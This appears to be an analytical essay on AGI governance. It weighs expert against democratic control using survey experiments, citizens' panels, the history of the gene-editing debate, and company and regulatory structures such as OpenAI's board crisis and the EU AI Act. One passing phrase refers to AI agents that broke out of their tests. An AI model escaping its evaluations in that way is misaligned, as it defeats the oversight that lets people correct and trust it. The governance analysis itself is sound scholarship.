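The idea appears in older descriptions of technocrats. Putnam quotes the political scientist Jean Meynaud, who wrote that technicians who meet opposition are tempted to attribute it to "ignorance or ill-will". Their reasoning is that if everyone basically wants the same things, people who disagree with a sound plan must have misunderstood it. A doctor among Putnam's officials told him that political conflicts were artificial, while an economist thought conflict unavoidable and even useful. In all three countries, the natural scientists were the most likely to stress shared interests.

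That is only indirect evidence that scientists hold the deficit model, since you can believe that people share most of their interests and still think they have good reasons to fear a particular machine. The UCL finding that AI researchers tend to hold this model is more direct, but the survey included no philosophers for comparison. Philosophers might have a deficit model of their own, in which engineers are calm about AGI because they have never studied ethics. Field's suggestion that AI professionals doubt the risks because they haven't read about them has the same form, with the experts in the place of the ignorant public.

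The deficit model may also be wrong about AI. Pew's experts were more hopeful than the public, but among Field's respondents, those who knew the terms used in safety research were more worried than those who didn't. So teaching people about AI might make them more hopeful or more worried, depending on what they learn, and wouldn't necessarily make them content to leave the decisions to others.

### How the gene-editing debate narrowed

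Few people will admit to wanting power for their own profession, so group interest is hard to detect by asking them. Historians and sociologists can instead look at who gained from an earlier dispute, as the sociologist John Evans did in *Playing God?* (2002) for American arguments about altering human genes.

Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, and Ritola, in *Playing God?*, describe the main steps.

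1. In the 1950s scientists did most of the talking. They discussed how to change human genes, and also what a better human being would be like.
2. In the mid-1960s theologians challenged those aims. They also stirred up public concern, and legislators began to consider limits on some research.
3. The scientists cut back their claims and said that they only wanted to relieve suffering. They lobbied against regulation and steered the debate into government advisory commissions.
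4. A new profession, bioethics, grew up around the commissions. Its members mostly asked which methods best served a few agreed principles, such as respect for patients' autonomy, and seldom asked what the science was for.

Evans calls a debate "thick" if it covers ends as well as means and "thin" if it takes the ends as given. Lazar and Pascal want the public to decide whether anyone should build AGI, which is a question for a thick debate. A debate about how to build it safely is thin, and engineers are best qualified to answer that question. A profession can therefore gain power by getting everyone to discuss methods, even if it hasn't won the argument over aims.

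Scientists displaced theologians, but the state also shaped who had authority over the debate. According to Chicago Reference's *Playing God?*, a summary of the book, authority passed from scientists to bioethicists because the state had become the authority in such matters. Evans, in *What is Bioethics?*, also emphasises the state, which began to use bioethicists' advice in the 1970s and 1980s. Officials found thin arguments more useful. Religious arguments lost ground, and so did secular ones, including arguments that an act was wrong whatever its results. The Christian Century points out that the public, which might have taken part through its elected representatives, also lost its place.

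Evans studied the literature systematically, using citation patterns to work out who was allied with whom. Wolpe admires the book but doubts part of the result. He objects that Evans counts people as bioethicists only if they argue in the thin way, which leaves out several founders of the field and makes bioethics look thin. Wolpe adds that bioethicists debate ultimate aims all the time in books, on television and at conferences. He thinks a government commission in a liberal democracy may be right to leave such questions to newspapers, churches and conversations at work.

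His last point gives technocrats a respectable defence, because an expert body that avoids the question of aims may be showing restraint, as long as somebody else with real power answers it. Lazar and Pascal complain that nobody else is answering it for AGI.

The scientists' motives are also unclear from the history. They gained from the commissions, but they may have sincerely believed that careful experts would do better than frightened legislators. The bioethicists gained even more. If group interest explains why engineers favor expert control, it may also explain why some ethicists and social scientists favor public deliberation, which creates work for the people who design, run and study it.

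Unlike those geneticists, many AI researchers work for well-funded companies and don't need a commission's approval. Some of the most eminent have also reopened the thick debate. Hinton and Bengio, for example, signed a call for a ban on superintelligence, which they probably would not have done if their only aim were more power for computer scientists.

### Too close to be sure

MacKenzie (1998), who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed in *The Certainty Trough* a curve that relates people's uncertainty about a technology to their distance from where knowledge about it is produced. He calls the idea that people trust a technology more the better they know it an oversimplification.

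- The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, because they remember the failed tests and the awkward assumptions.
- People who are committed to the technology but rely on others' accounts of it are the most certain. They form the trough, the lowest point on the curve of uncertainty.
- People who distrust the institution behind the technology, or who prefer a rival one, are the most uncertain of all.

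Applied to AI, the curve predicts that a researcher who trains models will be less sure of them than a manager who sells them, even though both may have computer science degrees. Many philosophers would be among the distant critics, but a philosopher who uses a chatbot every day and likes the company that makes it might be in the trough. If so, a comparison by degree groups together people from different parts of the curve.

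Müller and Bostrom's old survey loosely fits this, since people at the AGI conferences were more worried than the most cited AI authors. But who replied to the survey could also explain the difference.

Lahsen spent time with climate modellers, interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists around them, and found MacKenzie's diagram too simple. Several groups in different places built the models, so it was hard to say who produced knowledge about them and who merely used it. The modellers were also sometimes worse than certain users at seeing their own models' faults. Both points probably apply to AI. Hundreds of people may work on one large model, and an engineer who adapts another company's model is both a producer and a user. Outside testers sometimes find a fault that the builders missed, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI.

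The curve describes confidence, though. Someone certain that a system is safe may see no need for outside control, so closeness might explain how much oversight researchers want, but not who they think should provide it.

### When an employer looks like a degree

Computer scientists and philosophers tend to have different employers, and this alone could create a gap in their preferences. As an invented example, suppose that, whatever they studied, 60% of people in industry and 30% of academics prefer expert control of AGI. Suppose also that 70% of computer scientists and 10% of philosophers work in industry, and the rest are academics.

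| | From industry | From academia | Total preferring expert control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 70% × 60% = 42% | 30% × 30% = 9% | 51% |
| Philosophers | 10% × 60% = 6% | 90% × 30% = 27% | 33% |

The gap between fields is 18 percentage points, but computer scientists and philosophers at the same kind of employer are equally likely to prefer expert control. This suggests that what they learned in class doesn't directly explain the gap.

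A bigger survey wouldn't solve this. With 385 replies from each discipline, an 18-point gap would easily be statistically significant, which can rule out chance but not a hidden cause. The remedy is to compare people with the same kind of employer. But only about 39 of the 385 philosophers would work in industry, too few to detect even a 20-point difference reliably, so the organisers would have to recruit extra philosophers from companies.

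Surveys give some reason to worry about this. In Pew's survey, experts at universities and companies differed a lot in their confidence in AI companies, though the UCL team found little difference between sectors in opinions about who understands the risks best.

Comparing people with similar employers can also hide an effect of what they studied. Companies may hire computer scientists for their degrees, and working there may then change their minds. In that case, choosing computer science did lead them towards expert control, but through their jobs rather than their lectures. Or people who already favoured expert control may have been keener to work for a company. A survey taken on one day can't distinguish between these explanations.

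### Communities that cut across degrees

Researchers also pick up assumptions from the people they talk to, who may have studied other fields. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the AI safety community came to share its ideas. An epistemic culture is, roughly, a group's way of deciding what counts as knowledge.

Ahmed and colleagues trace three ideas that brought several communities together. One is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The others are existential risk and AI safety itself. They also describe four channels through which the ideas developed and spread:

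- online community-building, including careers advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions.

Careers advice can change what people work on after they finish their degrees, so a physicist and a philosopher who follow the same advice may end up at the same organisation, reading the same forum. Forecasting might encourage them to think about AGI in probabilities and to respect people with good records of prediction, which would make expert judgement more attractive. A prize lets its funder choose which question deserves an answer. These effects on views about governance are plausible guesses. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the AI safety community in depth, but not parallel communities, including those concerned with the harms AI already causes.

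The community's distance from universities may strengthen its influence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and left behind academia's drawbacks, and perhaps some of its strengths. People there have less contact with colleagues in their original discipline who might disagree.

In Graham's sample, colleagues from the Future of Humanity Institute appeared on both the technical and the philosophical side. If community matters more than training, these colleagues' views on governance should resemble each other more than they resemble the views of engineers or philosophers elsewhere.

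But a community that agrees about the danger can still disagree about who should have power over AGI. People also choose their communities, so selection is as much of a problem here as it is with degrees.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A randomised survey question could test for group interest. Researchers would ask computer scientists and philosophers whether a certain body should have the final say over training an AGI, and randomly vary whether that body is a panel of computer scientists, economists or philosophers, or an elected legislature. If computer scientists preferred any panel of experts to the legislature, that would suggest a general belief in expertise. If they supported only the panel of computer scientists, group interest would seem more likely, although they might sincerely think that only computer scientists know enough. Asking about a less technical decision,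 such as how to share the profits from AGI, would help to distinguish these two explanations, because computer scientists have no special knowledge of that.

To test the effect of closeness, a survey should ask what work people do, because among people with the same degree, some train large models, others build products with them, and others study them from outside. The survey could also ask who employs them, which forums they read and which conferences they attend.

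The same researchers should then answer again a few years later, especially those who have changed jobs. If academics who join a company already favoured expert control before they moved, the preference affects who applies or gets hired. If their views shift only after they arrive, the job is a better explanation. Answers from those who later return to universities would show whether the change lasts.

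University admissions could provide the best test of whether training shapes the preference. In some countries, a popular course admits everyone above a certain exam mark. Applicants who just miss the mark for computer science and study something else should be very similar to those who just reach it. If the two groups differed in their preference years later, the difference would be an effect of getting onto the course, including the jobs and friends that followed. The test would cover only applicants near the cut-off, and few of those who miss it will choose philosophy.

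If a panel study started with this autumn's new students, few of them would reach their first jobs before about 2030. The randomised question could go into the next survey of AI researchers.

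## What does the public want, and how well do citizens' panels decide?

AI researchers may not want to share control of AGI with the public, and the public may not want it either. If most people would rather leave AGI to scientists, a supporter of democratic governance who insists on a referendum seems to be ignoring their wishes. Polls only partly show what people would prefer, because pollsters usually ask whether people want AI regulated and seldom ask who should regulate it.

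People want AI regulated. The Pew Research Center found that Americans, like AI experts, mostly fear too little regulation rather than too much. In a University of Pennsylvania poll reported by ScienceBlog, even among those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country, 43% thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

### A choice experiment in seven countries

In an ordinary poll, somebody can agree that AI should be safe and that innovation matters without revealing which they would give up. A choice experiment makes people trade such goals off against each other. Researchers show them pairs of invented policies, vary the features of each policy at random, and ask which one they prefer. They can then work out how much a feature matters by comparing how often people pick policies with and without it.

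Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment of this kind from December 2025, with 14,239 adults in seven countries. Each person chose between nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The aim was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen technological innovation.
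- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

One pair might therefore consist of safety rules that companies write for the whole world and innovation rules that a government writes for its own country.

Proposals were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if they aimed for safety instead of innovation (about 56% versus 44%). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were much smaller, at roughly three points each.

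In about 43% of the pairs behind these averages, both proposals had the same feature. Without those pairs, the figures imply that people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time, but government over firms only about 53% of the time. So people had a fairly clear preference about what regulation should achieve and a much weaker one about who should write it.

Even the weaker preference may be partly an effect of the survey. Support for government was three or four points higher on the second and third topics people saw than on the first, which suggests that they had hardly any preference when they started.

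The overall figures also hide large differences between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
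| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

China and the United States, the two countries whose publics did not favour international rules, are also the two leading AI powers. An international body would therefore have the least popular support in the countries whose cooperation it would need most.

About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to tick "Radio" and "TikTok" whatever news they followed. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so inattention probably made the effects look smaller than they are. In Britain, India and South Africa, the online panels also included few people with little schooling, so the analysis gives some respondents there more than 16 times the average weight.

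Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The effect of safety on choices was 8.5 points smaller in the first group, and the effect of government control was 8.6 points larger. Most AI researchers would belong to the first group. A gap between researchers and the public in a survey may therefore reflect social class, in which case lawyers or bankers would also differ from the public in this way. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

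### Experts inside the government

"Government authorities" could mean an elected minister, a parliament or an unelected agency scientist. People who chose government over technology firms rejected self-regulation by companies, but they did not choose between technocracy and democracy.

The most popular combination in the experiment was international safety rules written by governments. Lundgren and Tallberg think the EU's AI Act comes close to it. But Unver, in *From Technocracy to Democracy*, calls the Act an example of a technocratic approach that relies on specialised, expert-driven tools, and asks whether it can do anything about the lack of democracy in AI governance. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise a forthcoming chapter that similarly criticises the Act for focusing too much on technical and expert-led governance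 and too little on citizens' participation. If these critics are right, the regulation people like best may already be fairly technocratic.

The experiment would have been much more useful here if it had included a fourth feature for who has the final say, such as a legislature or an agency of scientists.

### Whom would Americans trust to run advanced AI?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked about institutions more directly in a March and April 2025 survey of 2,000 adults from a panel weighted to represent the country. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the results.

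Respondents rated how important it was for a "responsible entity" to oversee the most capable AI systems, and 78% gave at least 6 out of 10, including 48% who gave a 10. The word "responsible" makes such oversight hard to object to, since few people would prefer an irresponsible entity.

The next question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" People could choose the US government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, a foreign government, no oversight, or none of the above. "None of the above" was the most popular single answer. More than half of the people who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships.

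Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. Some people may have meant that, but others may have thought that nobody should run such systems, or wanted an option that wasn't listed, such as scientists or Congress. The question also asks who should operate AI, which is different from who should govern it. You can trust an airline to fly the plane and still want a public regulator to inspect it.

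The support for multinational partnerships is surprising because 72% of the same people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. People who cared more about oversight were keener on sharing control with other countries. Each extra point of concern about oversight, on a ten-point scale, raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, compared with 12% for the US government. People who worried about Chinese leadership leaned towards the US government and American firms instead, so fear of a race seems to reduce support for international control.

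Neither study asked whether anyone should build AGI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed American adults about AGI and superintelligence and found that they preferred "strong, independent oversight", which conflicts with the companies' stated aims. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and it encourages independent researchers to run more such surveys. "Independent" is also ambiguous. If it means independent of companies, an elected government would qualify, but if it also means independent of politicians, respondents may want an expert agency.

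### Experts or politicians?

No large survey seems to have asked the public whether experts or elected officials should regulate AGI. The closest is a small Swiss survey from 2025, for which the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports who the respondents thought should have the main responsibility for governing AI.

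| Who should have primary responsibility | Share |
|---|---|
| The Swiss government | 31% |
| Don't know | 27% |
| Independent bodies, such as NGOs and expert committees | 17% |
| The European Union | 8% |
| International organisations | 7% |
| Technology companies | 6% |

Almost twice as many respondents wanted the government to be in charge as wanted independent bodies to be, even though respondents trusted academics more than politicians. 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies.

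Only about one in ten people replied to the survey, and Swiss citizens vote directly on policies unusually often. Even so, the low figure for companies is a problem for anyone who wants frontier developers' own researchers to control AGI.

Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023) put a similar question to American computer science professors, who favoured a new federal AI department over Congress, the president or a global agreement. This is consistent with computer scientists leaning towards expert control, but the professors may have wanted ordinary delegation, since a department would answer to the president and Congress could rewrite its powers. The survey included no experts from other fields, so the professors can't be compared with philosophers.

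Political scientists have studied public support for experts more thoroughly outside AI, and the results depend heavily on how they measure it. An analysis from LSE (2016) uses surveys that asked whether it would be good to have unelected experts make political decisions. In 2015, 83% of Poles, 84% of Romanians and more than half of Americans were positive about the idea. LSE warns that respondents may have different experts in mind. One might imagine economists replacing a corrupt cabinet, while another imagines a doctor advising the health minister.

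Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, used a stricter measure in nine European countries. They asked about three attitudes:

- expertise, or how far people think that knowledgeable specialists are better than politicians
- elitism, which concerns rule by a knowledgeable few
- anti-politics, a rejection of ordinary party politics.

They then used a statistical method to group people with similar patterns of answers. About 12% of citizens had a technocratic profile, and 13% to 20% did in southern and eastern Europe. These people were better educated than populists, more interested in politics and more trusting of political institutions. They were dissatisfied with how representative government works, but they weren't ignorant or apathetic.

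Many more people wanted more expertise in politics than wanted experts to rule. A voter can, for example, want ministers who understand AI and still want the right to vote them out. Even citizens with populist attitudes, who disliked elites, wanted more expertise.

Eri Bertsou has since turned to AI in a forthcoming chapter with A. Zenklusen, "Democracy and Technocracy in the Age of AI". According to Pournaras and colleagues, the chapter compares decisions led by human experts with decisions based on AI. Both promise efficiency and good use of evidence, but AI decisions are harder to understand, question or hold anyone accountable for. The chapter is about governing with AI, not about who should govern AI, but it does suggest that people who are happy to let scientists decide may have good reason to object if those scientists hand the decision to AI.

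### If people would rather have experts

If a better survey found that 70% of people wanted scientists to have the final say over AGI, a technocrat would welcome the result. The technocrat could add that most people have jobs and families and don't want to spend their evenings on AI policy, so making them take part would not be respectful.

But a technocrat who relies on the survey has accepted that the public's wishes count. If opinion changed after a disaster, then by the same argument, the scientists would have to give up their power. Technocrats can avoid this by claiming that experts should rule because they get better results, whatever anyone prefers, but then the 70% doesn't support their case.

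A supporter of democratic governance can answer that people who choose to rely on experts are still exercising control, provided that they can change their minds. This is ordinary delegation, and it supports delegating to a government agency more than to a company's researchers, since people who vaguely favour experts haven't authorised any particular firm.

Democratic control of AGI is difficult to defend if the public wants to give up that control permanently. Its supporters have to say that even a 70% majority should not be allowed to do this, because it would also take away the vote of the other 30% and of everyone who grows up later. I think that answer is right, but it means the case for democratic control can't rest entirely on what people say they want.

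### Forty people over two weekends

Polls mostly record what people think before they have had much time to consider a subject. Someone who has never heard of a dangerous-capability threshold has no settled view on who should set it. Citizens' panels are supposed to show what people would think if they had time and good information.

The organisers of the Swiss survey, who included the University of Geneva, also used it to recruit a citizens' panel. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 said they were willing and able to spend four days on AI. The organisers drew 40 of them by a lottery weighted so that the panel would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

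The lottery corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with university degrees made up 44% of those who answered the survey, 49% of the volunteers and 38% of the final group. People on the political right made up 11%, 7% and 8% of the same three groups. But the lottery could choose only from the 2.5% of invited people who had replied and volunteered. They may have differed from everyone else in ways the organisers didn't measure, and the report says members were unusually active voters.

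The assembly met in November 2025. Members started by learning about AI and agreeing on rules for their discussions, such as sharing speaking time fairly. They then chose the issues they thought most important and wrote 20 proposals, including:

- a federal office for AI
- long-term public funding for research
- help for people who need to change careers
- labels for work made by humans
- a law on the ethical use of AI.

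Their general message was "AI, good servant, bad master". They wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own, and freedom for people not to use AI. They also thought AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and asked politicians to act without delay.

The call for a federal office is typical of how such panels mix democracy with expertise. Forty members of the public asked for an institution presumably staffed by specialists, rather than for the power to run AI policy themselves.

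### What happened to the advice?

Neither university could carry out the proposals. The universities published the final report in February 2026 and addressed it to politicians and society in general. Nobody had promised to follow it or even reply.

An earlier citizens' jury in Ireland had the same problem. Its 24 members met between September and December 2024 to consider AI in healthcare. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury made 25 recommendations, including strong legislation, and held that AI "should always work alongside humans". IPPOSI, a body that brings together patients' groups, scientists and industry, organised the jury. It can lobby the government but can't make law.

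Irish politicians have shown interest in the method. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee made 85 recommendations, including a national citizens' assembly on AI and digital technology, according to the public broadcaster RTÉ. The committee's vice-chair repeated the call in June 2026, although his party was in government (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ireland was also preparing to open a national AI office, but EU law already required member states to appoint authorities for AI, so the jury deserves little credit for that.

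The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly for the United Kingdom. A permanent assembly would not have to recruit new members each time a company announced a model, and it could ask ministers how they had acted on its last report. The recommendation came from stakeholders, not from randomly chosen members of the public.

Unlike the Cambridge review board on gene splicing, the AI panels had neither a sponsor with legal power nor a pause in the work they were judging.

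### Do people change their minds for good reasons?

Researchers can test whether deliberation changes people's views and whether the better arguments cause those changes, but nobody can yet check whether a panel's advice on AGI is right.

The Deliberative Poll is the best method for measuring changes in opinion. A sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers without joining the discussions. This comparison matters for AI because opinions can shift within weeks of an accident or a new product, and the organisers could otherwise mistake that shift for an effect of deliberation.

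In October 2025 Stanford University held such a poll on the proposals in a Colorado AI law, with 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, rather than generative AI such as chatbots. The subject suited a panel well because members could judge specific, written proposals.

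An earlier experiment, listed in Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, tested whether deliberation affected support for using AI in public decisions, such as where to settle refugees and whether to grant parole. Participants became more supportive after learning about these specific uses. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier Deliberative Polls have also made people more optimistic about AI.

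This gives some support to the deficit model, but the participants had learned about particular public services, not about agents that broke out of their tests. Becoming more willing to use AI is also different from becoming more willing to let experts control it.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when speakers in a discussion expressed support for a position, the group's opinion later tended to move towards it. This link was stronger when speakers justified their statements well, but novel arguments did not strengthen it.

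The result about justification is encouraging, since a technocrat might expect lay people to follow whoever talks most confidently. But it is a correlation, and a well-justified statement can be wrong. A fluent expert who leaves out an inconvenient fact might also score highly for justification. The result about novelty fits less well with Landemore's argument that varied groups do well because someone may see what the others have missed. If new arguments have no special influence, a group may hear the missing point without changing its mind.

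### Small groups and chosen questions

Even a perfectly random panel can disagree with the public it represents. Suppose 45% of the population would support a ban on AGI after hearing all the evidence, so voters would reject it in an informed referendum. The table gives the chance that a panel would support the ban, assuming members decide independently.

| Size of panel | Margin of error | Chance that a majority supports the ban |
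|---|---|---|
| 24 (the Irish jury) | 20 points either way | about 24% |
| 40 (the Swiss assembly) | 15 points either way | about 21% |
| 202 (Stanford's national sample) | 7 points either way | about 7% |

A panel of 40 would therefore give the wrong impression roughly one time in five. That error rate is tolerable for advice on labelling but too high for a binding decision about whether to build AGI. Holding several panels at once would help, because the organisers could see whether the results agreed.

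Condorcet's theorem assumes that members decide independently, but real panel members are meant to talk to each other. The theorem therefore offers less protection if one persuasive speaker misleads the others. Using separate panels that never meet would help with this too.

A larger group wouldn't remove the influence of the organisers, who write the question, choose the witnesses and prepare the reading. The Swiss assembly, hosted by a university's AI centre, recommended long-term funding for research. Its members may have had excellent reasons, and nothing suggests that anyone pushed them, but a sceptic would find the recommendation more convincing if the host had no stake in research budgets. Choosing witnesses for a panel on AGI would be even harder, because experts' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of more than 100.

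The question a panel is asked matters even more than the witnesses it hears. Meta and Stanford's second Community Forum, described in Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, asked people in several countries about chatbots and their place in society. The Irish jury considered healthcare, and the Stanford poll considered decisions made by algorithms. Only members of the Swiss assembly could choose their own issues. They could have discussed a ban on AGI, but their assembly has little influence over companies in California.

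Few panels seem to have considered whether to build AGI. Members would need to hear from people who expect it to cause a catastrophe, people who expect it to cure diseases, and people who think it is decades away. Four days would probably not be enough, given that the Cambridge board spent nearly four months considering a single kind of laboratory.

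## How do existing and proposed institutions combine expertise with public control?

Even good advice from a citizens' panel changes nothing unless someone with power over a developer has to act on it. Four questions help locate that power: who sets the agenda, who supplies the expertise, who can stop a project, and who can remove the people in charge. The first eight rows of the table cover arrangements that companies or lawmakers have set up or proposed, and the last four cover proposals for governing AGI.

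| Arrangement | Who sets the agenda | Who supplies the expertise | Who can stop a project | Who can remove the decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Managers and the board | Company staff | Managers, the board or its safety committee | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Managers and the board | Company staff | Managers or the board | A trust that can elect most of the directors |
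| EU AI Office | EU lawmakers, through the AI Act | Officials and a panel of scientists | The European Commission, within the EU market | The European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | State legislators | Independent auditors | Nobody, through an audit alone | Voters, who elect the legislators |
| California SB 813, as introduced | The attorney general and private certifiers | The certifiers | Nobody, though a certifier can refuse approval | The attorney general, who can drop a certifier |
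| California AB 1405 | State legislators | Auditors who enrol with the state | Nobody, through an audit alone | Voters, who elect the legislators |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed it | Company staff and an outside auditor | The company | Whoever controls the company's board |
| Embedded evaluators | The company | Outsiders with an employee's access | The company | Whoever controls the company's board |
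| Decentralised AI market | Developers and customers | Any developer who joins | No single party | Nobody, since there is no central office |
| US-led allied partnership | The US government, after consulting others | Companies and governments | The US government, though allies can leave | American voters |
| Interim multilateral project | Member governments, by weighted vote | The project's staff | Member governments | Each country's voters, for their own government |
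| Supervisor with a power to stop | The company, within set limits | An independent team inside the company | That team, for a short list of actions | An independent body |

Nearly every arrangement has plenty of experts. Far fewer give anyone outside the company the power to stop it.

### OpenAI's board used its power and lost it

Until 2025, a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business. The non-profit's directors owed their duty to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used their legal right to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

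The directors backed down within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Microsoft had committed some $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that deal at risk. Altman returned, and only one of the four directors who had voted against him stayed on the board.

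A law firm that reviewed the crisis for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about safety or the pace of development. The crisis is therefore limited evidence about whether a board can halt a dangerous project, but it did show that a company's experts could overrule its directors. A government that took over a frontier developer might have the same problem, because it could seize the computers but couldn't make the researchers work.

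In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its non-profit's control of the company. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law in their states, were examining the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in charge, and a revised version of the restructuring took effect that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints and can dismiss the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model.

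The attorneys general also obtained conditions, including one that requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, so charity law gave the public a little influence over OpenAI that no AI law had provided. That influence was limited because these officials have no general say over what OpenAI trains. When the restructuring took effect, the Foundation and the company had nearly the same board members, so the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors were largely those directors themselves.

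Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors, so they don't answer to the public, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without their consent. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop a project is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, the trust's power is still a claim, and OpenAI's old board failed when its power was tested.

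### A regulator with a scientific panel

The EU's AI Act separates expertise from authority more clearly than any of the company structures. The European Commission appoints a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send a formal alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office can then demand documents and evaluate the model. If the concern proves justified, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

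So scientists raise the alarm, but officials who answer to elected politicians decide what to do. This is ordinary delegation, and it would satisfy many technocrats and democrats. Its weak point is that the European Parliament can dismiss the Commission only as a whole, with two-thirds of the votes cast. It is hard to imagine members doing that over one bad decision about a model. They are more likely to question the officials in public or amend the law.

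Rost calls the Act the most democratically authorised AI regulation in the world, but rates its legitimacy and accountability as "strained". Lawmakers left technical bodies to work out what requirements such as fairness and human oversight mean in practice, and those bodies lack the Parliament's mandate. Critics also complained that industry had better access than civil society while the Commission was preparing the code of practice for general-purpose models. The powers to withdraw or recall a model apply mainly to models on the European market, so a company that trained an AGI in California and used it only internally might escape them.

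Britain's AI Security Institute has skilled evaluators, and some developers have let them test models before release. But a minister created the institute without legislation, and Rost notes that it can't compel a company to share a model or stop the company from releasing one that the institute thinks is unsafe. Rost therefore gives the institute the lowest rating, "failing", for its ability to correct the systems it examines.

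### Who audits the auditors?

American states have been trying to use outside experts as intermediaries between AI developers and the public. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers. An audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own safety rules, and a court, legislature or newspaper could then act on that finding. Audits cover the information stage in Bovens's account of accountability, but someone other than the auditor has to impose consequences.

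California's SB 813, as state senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have gone further in handing regulation to private experts by having the attorney general license private bodies to set safety standards and certify models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits for injury or property damage. Private bodies could recruit experts faster than a government agency because they can pay more. But if developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient, much as credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's licence, though probably only after noticing that its standards had slipped.

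AB 1405, another California bill, addresses part of that problem by regulating auditors. They would have to enrol with a state agency before auditing AI systems, and people could report their misconduct to the agency. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen as an example of what can happen when auditors depend on the firms they check. It earned millions from the energy company Enron, approved its accounts and collapsed along with it. A register might help a state spot an unreliable auditor, but it wouldn't remove the financial dependence.

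### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it adds no regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control:

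- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemical weapons.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

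None of these layers gives the auditor, the government or the public any power to stop a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also leaves out a common government-appointed auditor and a single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to them as "police yourselves" in the *Axios* article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

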